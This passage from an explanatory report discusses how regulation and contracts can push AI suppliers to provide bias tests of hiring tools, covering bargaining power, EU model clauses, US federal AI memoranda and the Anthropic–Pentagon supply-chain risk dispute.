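Bargaining power explains the result. Suppose 200 employers each pay the software firm $10,000 a year. If one of them insists on seeing bias tests, the firm can refuse and risk only 0.5% of its revenue. If a law bars 120 of them from using a tool unless its maker provides the tests, refusing puts $1.2 million at risk, or 60% of the firm's revenue. The firm would do better to promise the tests in its standard contract, which might also benefit the other 80 employers. It would then need information from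 the model's developer, and many other firms would be asking for the same information.

Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist, partly because nobody can reliably predict what an agentic system will do. Confidentiality is another obstacle, and customers also need to know enough about the technology to ask for the right information. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what firms should obtain from suppliers. Such guidance would not bind suppliers, but it would make refusal harder to justify in negotiations. Microsoft funded the research, but the paper's conclusion that regulation should reach suppliers hardly favours a large supplier like Microsoft.

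The evidence comes from ordinary outsourcing, and hiring is regulated differently from finance. A bank needs the regulator's permission to operate, so it is reluctant to sign a contract that breaks the rules. An employer needs no licence to recruit, and New York City's weak enforcement of its audit law suggests that many employers would feel less pressure to insist on the terms.

Some customers may also prefer not to receive information that others could use against them. Reed and colleagues point out that a single discovery of bias could reveal breaches of financial, data-protection and AI rules at once. A law that gives employers a right to see test results should therefore also require them to exercise that right.

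When contracts are not enough, a government can regulate the supplier directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in tests of how it would handle a disruption. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the government to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. The scheme is meant to keep the financial system stable, so it would not lead to bias tests of hiring tools.

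### What public buyers can demand

A public body can ask for test results because it is the customer. In 2025, a group of procurement specialists updated the EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, with the European Commission's support. The clauses include a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Under the full version, the supplier promises to meet many of the AI Act's requirements, covering risk management, documentation, record-keeping and audits. A city council buying a ranking tool now could use it to get these protections before the Act's own duties start.

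The clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. They mainly give the council information, so a council that wants applicants to see the test results should add a promise to publish them, such as paragraph 5 of the illustrative clause. It should settle this before signing, because the supplier may later insist that they are confidential.

In the US, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the main federal approach in two April 2025 memoranda. The first, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Tools for screening federal job applicants count as high-impact by default. An agency that cannot inspect the model must test it another way, for example by sending it questions and examining the answers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements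 in particular cases.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms that let them test and monitor the AI they buy and meet the first memorandum's requirements. The agency, as deployer, must evaluate the tool because the government instructs it to, and the supplier's contract only makes the evaluation possible.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and covers large language models. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report problems. They can also ask for more, including evaluation results. The memorandum implements an executive order about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", so it mainly addresses political bias. A supplier could satisfy it by testing how a model answers questions about elections, without testing whether the model scores men's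 and women's résumés differently.

None of these memoranda requires an agency to publish its suppliers' test reports, but agencies publish lists of how they use AI, which could tell a journalist where to start asking for the reports. Private employers don't have to publish such lists, but they may benefit if suppliers prepare better documents to win federal contracts and then offer the same documents to all their customers.

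### When the buyer rejects the supplier's conditions

A powerful buyer can also refuse terms that its supplier wants. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute concerned limits on use, and Anthropic had not asked the Pentagon to evaluate anything or publish the results.

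On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

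The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This could make a military buyer less willing to accept a testing duty, because a developer that can suspend a customer over a missing test keeps some control over a system the customer depends on. The buyer might agree to run the test but refuse to let a supplier enforce it.
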